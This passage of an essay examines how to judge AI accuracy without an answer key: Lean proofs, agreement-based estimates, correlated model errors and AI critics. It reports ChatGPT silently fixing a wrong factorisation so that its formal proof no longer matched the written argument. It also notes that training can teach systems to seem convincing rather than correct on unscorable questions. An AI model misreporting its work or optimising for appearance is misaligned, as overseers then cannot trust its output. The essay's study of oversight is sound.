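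An expert can usually read the statement easily, but not always. To state the theorem that classifies finite simple groups, the company Axiom needed about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena wrote, nobody was known to have checked them all carefully.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how accurately their AI agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as having the right meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages helped it produce more valid code, but nearly half of that gain was in translations that failed the test of meaning.

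Newer models make far fewer mistakes. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those by the older GPT-5.2. A closer review of the 54 well-formed translations that the judge rejected found only four real errors. The judges also had to be tested against known answers. On a random sample of another system's translations, they agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

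### A proved theorem with a doubtful explanation

A formal proof doesn't vouch for the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked ChatGPT to turn a wrong argument into a Lean proof. The argument concerned the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², although the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT quietly used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the formal proof valid, but a reader who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken.

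Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in OpenAI's paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching estimate in the Lean code uses five and is proved differently. The Lean code still proves the theorem, but the paper's argument needs the same scrutiny as any other because it doesn't accurately describe the proof that the kernel checked.

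A certificate also covers only one theorem, not the system that found it. Someone who trusts a model's next unchecked proof because Lean accepted its last one is relying on the model's track record. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### Questions that resist formal statement

Outside mathematics, people can formalise parts of a question. For example, if an appeal is due within 30 days of a judgment given on 3 March, a program can prove that the deadline is 2 April, but not that the 30-day rule applies to this kind of case. Similarly, a proof that aircraft software meets its requirements doesn't show that the requirements are right.

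Part of the difficulty is that ordinary language is ambiguous. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. Their result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't prevent an expert from reading a particular statement correctly. But legal terms such as "reasonable" or "good faith" are often deliberately left open, and courts decide what they mean only as disputes arise.

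Partial proofs could still reduce the work of review. Suppose a memo's conclusion depends on 12 steps, of which nine are logic or calculation and three need a lawyer's judgement. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 12 would be right only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If a checker guaranteed the nine formal steps, that would rise to 86% (0.95³), and the partner would have only three steps to examine. Neither the checker nor the partner's review of those three steps would catch a controlling decision that the memo had overlooked.

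## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

For some client questions, a law firm has no proof and no lawyer who can tell whether the memo is right. The firm can't match its trust to observed accuracy on those questions, because nobody has been able to check the answers. Statisticians can still estimate accuracy by giving the same questions to several judges, such as doctors, blood tests or AI models, and counting how often they agree.

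### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose two AI systems answer the same yes-or-no questions about whether clients can enforce certain clauses. Both are right at the same rate, p, and their errors are independent, so one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives an agreement rate of

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Two AI systems answering the same yes-or-no questions agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally accurate, make errors independently and agree on 82% of the questions, each could be right 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An accuracy of 10% would produce the same agreement rate, so ruling it out requires knowing that the systems do better than a coin flip.

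One agreement rate can't determine two different accuracies, but three judges form three pairs, and three rates are enough to determine three accuracies. If a₁₂ is the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Combining this with the matching equations for the other two pairs gives

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2a₂₃ − 1)]

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree 86% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 77%, and 2 and 3 agree 74%, their accuracies are 95%, 90% and 80%.

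A judge may also be better at recognising one answer than another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) allows for this in a method for patient records whose true entries nobody knows. The method starts with a guess at the judges' error rates. It uses these rates to estimate the right answers, then uses those answers to revise the rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

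With three judges and yes-or-no questions, this version has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge, and the share of questions whose right answer is yes. Three judges can give eight combinations of answers, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for calculating the unknowns from these numbers. That leaves no data to test whether the judges' errors are independent.

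In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) needed only two medical tests to estimate error rates without an answer key. They gave both tests to two groups of people, one with much more disease than the other, and assumed that each test had the same error rates in both groups and that the two tests' errors were independent. They thought independence was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

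Estimating accuracy from agreement has also worked for machines. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, adapted the idea to computer programs that sort items into two classes. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added logical rules, such as that an item can't belong to two exclusive categories, and came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets. They could measure that error only because they had the right answers to compare with, as Hui and Walter had the cultures.

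### When judges share mistakes

Now suppose that the two legal systems learned from the same misleading material, and that on 20% of the questions it leads both to the same wrong answer. On the other 80% their errors are independent, and each is right at rate q. Agreement of 82% then means that

0.82 = 0.2 + 0.8 × [q² + (1 − q)²]

This gives a q of about 87%, so each system's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.87, or about 70%. The firm would see the same answers as before.

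| Questions on which both systems are bound to make the same mistake | Accuracy that fits 82% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 59% |

The difference is larger for a firm that checks only the questions on which the systems disagree. About 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong if their errors are independent, compared with 26% if they share errors on 20% of questions. If a faulty memo costs $10,000, as before, each unchecked answer costs the firm about $120 on average in the first case and $2,600 in the second.

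Adding an independent judge can make the estimates worse. Suppose a lawyer who is right 90% of the time answers the same questions, and the lawyer's errors are independent of the systems'. Each system agrees with the lawyer about 66% of the time. The three-judge formula then rates the systems at 90% and the lawyer at 70%, when the true figures are 70% and 90%. The systems' shared mistakes raise their estimated accuracy and lower the lawyer's. In a master's thesis on such methods, Torrance (1994) also found that they underestimate the error rates of judges who err together and overestimate those of independent judges in the same group.

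Pepe and Janes describe a real case in which 666 people whose true condition was known took three hearing tests. For people who tested positive on all three, the method estimated a 99% chance of impaired hearing, but 63% were actually impaired.

With more judges, statisticians can add shared errors to the model, but they have to decide which judges share them. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that with few tests, statisticians may be unable to tell from the data which assumption about shared errors is right, and a wrong one biases the estimated accuracies. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, which concerns tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, this problem typically persists with as many as ten tests.

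The missing assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of why the judges err. Pepe and Janes's published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that a justification must rest partly on "biological knowledge about mechanisms giving rise to test results". For AI systems, the corresponding knowledge is how they were trained and how they reach answers. Warranted trust draws on the same knowledge.

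### How often language models err together

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

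Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the key. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges carry as much information as

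k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured φ of 0.39 makes nine judges worth about 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of similar skill would be right in 99.99% of such cases. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the sentences are ones on which people disagree, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

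When a single model repeats an answer, that is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed models' responses to graduate-level science questions, each answered 50 times. When GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

Shared training probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. Different companies also train their models on much of the same public text. If hundreds of websites summarise a decision without mentioning that a later court overruled it, two models can easily both rely on the overruled decision. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors even when they come from different companies and have different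 architectures, so choosing a second model from a different developer may not help much.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested that remedy on 15 models from five families. If two models err at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

Pr(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. They would both be wrong on 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and on 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' verdicts. In their data, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different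 families. With another method, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

All these studies needed an answer key to count shared errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, which inflates the count. This may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, because mistakes in the key make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models. It can't explain everything, since Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

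### Errors that show without a key

Some conclusions need no assumption about causes. When two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18% of questions, then for every 100 questions they make at least 18 errors between them, so their average accuracy can't exceed 91%. But it could be as low as 9%, because both might be wrong every time they agree.

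Contradictions also reveal errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, and two models that each accept both have made the same mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone were enough to prove, without an answer key, that at least 2% to 11% were false.

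The remaining shared errors were consistent because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. This looks the same as both models being right, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no count of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish the two cases. Training a system to avoid contradicting itself may therefore hide its errors without correcting them.

### Scoring a small sample

Scoring a few answers can settle questions that thousands of unscored answers can't, such as whether two systems make the same errors. The firm's lawyers could research 50 questions drawn at random from those on which its two systems agree. They should find about one wrong answer if the systems' errors are independent, and about 13 if the systems share errors on 20% of all questions. Fifty checks will almost certainly distinguish these two cases, though they won't measure accuracy precisely.

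NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* describes a similar result from medical statistics. Albert and Dodd found that when doctors learn the true condition of even a small percentage of patients, the estimated error rates no longer depend much on what the statisticians assume about shared errors.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human-scored answers needed by more than half. With such a judge, the firm would still need to redo at least 100 memos, and have the judge score the rest, to match the precision it gets from redoing 200. All this assumes that somebody can score the sample correctly.

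### When the key is wrong

Researchers tested an earlier generation of medical software by scoring its diagnoses of asthma and bronchitis against a physician's. Hui and Walter point out that this inflates the software's error rate, because it counts every mistake the physician makes as the software's. Walter and Irwig warned in 1988 against assuming that a senior clinician is always right.

The problem grows as systems approach or overtake the people who write the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, then went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. All the disputed answers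 were right, which brought the model's score to 49 out of 50. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so the key had to allow more than one answer.

If a key is wrong at rate k, and the system and the key never make the same mistake, then

score = p × (1 − k)

A perfect system would score 97% against an answer key with 3% errors. The firm's 94% could be too low for the same reason. If its senior lawyers are wrong about 3% of the questions they research, the system's real accuracy is about 97%, and about six of the 12 memos they marked as faulty are sound.

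Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If the lawyers and the system miss the same controlling decision, the memo counts as correct. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong, as seems to have happened with the physics problems, can raise a system's score but never lower it. An error shared by the expert and the model would go uncorrected, and some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which could produce shared errors. Such errors are unlikely because the answers can't be guessed, but a fairer correction would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

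The disagreements in physics were useful because they gave the experts a reason to look again, and the experts could recognise the right answer when they did. Reworking the calculation settled the matter better than a third vote would have. If the experts had been unable to follow the calculation, they would have known only that somebody was wrong.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People who can score only the easier questions may hope to extrapolate to the harder ones. Suppose a firm finds that a system is right on 98% of the questions a trainee can score, 96% of those that need a partner to score them and 94% of those that need a specialist. Extending the straight line through these figures gives 92% for questions that nobody in the firm can score.

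The prediction assumes that the system handles the hardest questions the same way it handles the others. The program that looked up sums in a table was perfect up to 999 and useless beyond it, and no one could have predicted that failure from a trend in its scores. The firm can partly test the assumption by hiding the specialists' scores, predicting them from the scores on easier questions, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores. A match would show only that the trend held for one more step.

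The way AI systems are trained gives a particular reason to expect their accuracy to drop on questions nobody can check. Developers can reward correct answers only on questions that somebody can score. On the rest, they can reward only what looks correct to a grader, so a system may have learned to be convincing on those questions rather than right.

People's sense of which questions are hard may also be a poor guide to a model's accuracy, since current models fail some visual questions that almost anyone can answer. Signs of error may not carry over from one subject to another either. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two models had accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets.

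### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes a later event reveals the correct answer, as when a court rules on a clause. To estimate overall accuracy from such cases, the firm has to assume that the questions with known outcomes resemble the rest, and its own advice can make this false. Suppose clients sue only when the firm advises them in a memo that a clause is enforceable. If 100 such memos lead to judgments and 90 prove right, the firm can estimate its accuracy only for memos that give this advice. If it wrongly advises clients to give up in another 100 memos, no court hears those cases, so its measured accuracy stays at 90%.

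The firm could remove this bias only if some randomly chosen clients went to court regardless of the memo. It would be wrong for a lawyer to propose this, and no client would agree. Lenders can do something similar more easily by approving a few small loans that their system would have refused.

### Models that criticise each other

Unlike a voter, a critic can give a reason for its objection. If the objection is that a memo overlooks a decision, a lawyer can read the decision and see whether the objection is sound. Confirming an omission may take minutes, while finding one takes a fresh search of the law. When objections can be checked this way, the lawyer doesn't need to trust the critic.

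When the critic finds no errors, it is hard to know what to conclude, because a critic with the same training as the model may share its errors. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The graders overrated less accurate models, because they accepted errors they shared, and underrated more accurate ones, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

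Two critics can be used to estimate how many faults both have missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose one critic finds 40 faults in a batch of memos, the other finds 30, lawyers confirm them all, and 20 are the same. The second critic found half of the first one's faults. If the critics work independently, it probably found half of all the faults, so there are

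40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the critics have found 50 faults, which leaves an estimated ten. But if the memos contain another 40 faults that neither critic can detect, the counts would be the same and 50 faults would remain. Even when every objection has been checked, the estimate of remaining faults depends on why the critics miss some.

### Does each kind of trust need the other?

According to the relocation argument, warranted trust usually depends on outputs that somebody has checked. Accuracy estimates made without an answer key seem to depend, in turn, on warrant. In the example of the two legal systems, changing only the assumed cause of their errors lowered the estimate from 90% to 70%, even though their answers stayed the same.

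This need not be circular, because the firm can check its two systems on different questions from the ones it makes estimates about. It could measure how often they make the same mistake on 500 questions that courts have settled, and use that rate to correct its estimate for unsettled ones. It would still need a reason, based on the systems' training or mechanism, to think that they share mistakes just as often on unsettled questions.

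Neither warrant nor measured accuracy depends entirely on the other. Some warrant comes from proof instead of checked outputs, and people who know nothing about how a system works can measure its accuracy with a fair random sample and a sound answer key. Without a proof or a key, people can still count contradictions and disagreements, but these can only show that a system is worse than they hoped. To conclude from unchecked answers that the system is good, they need some knowledge of what makes it right or wrong.
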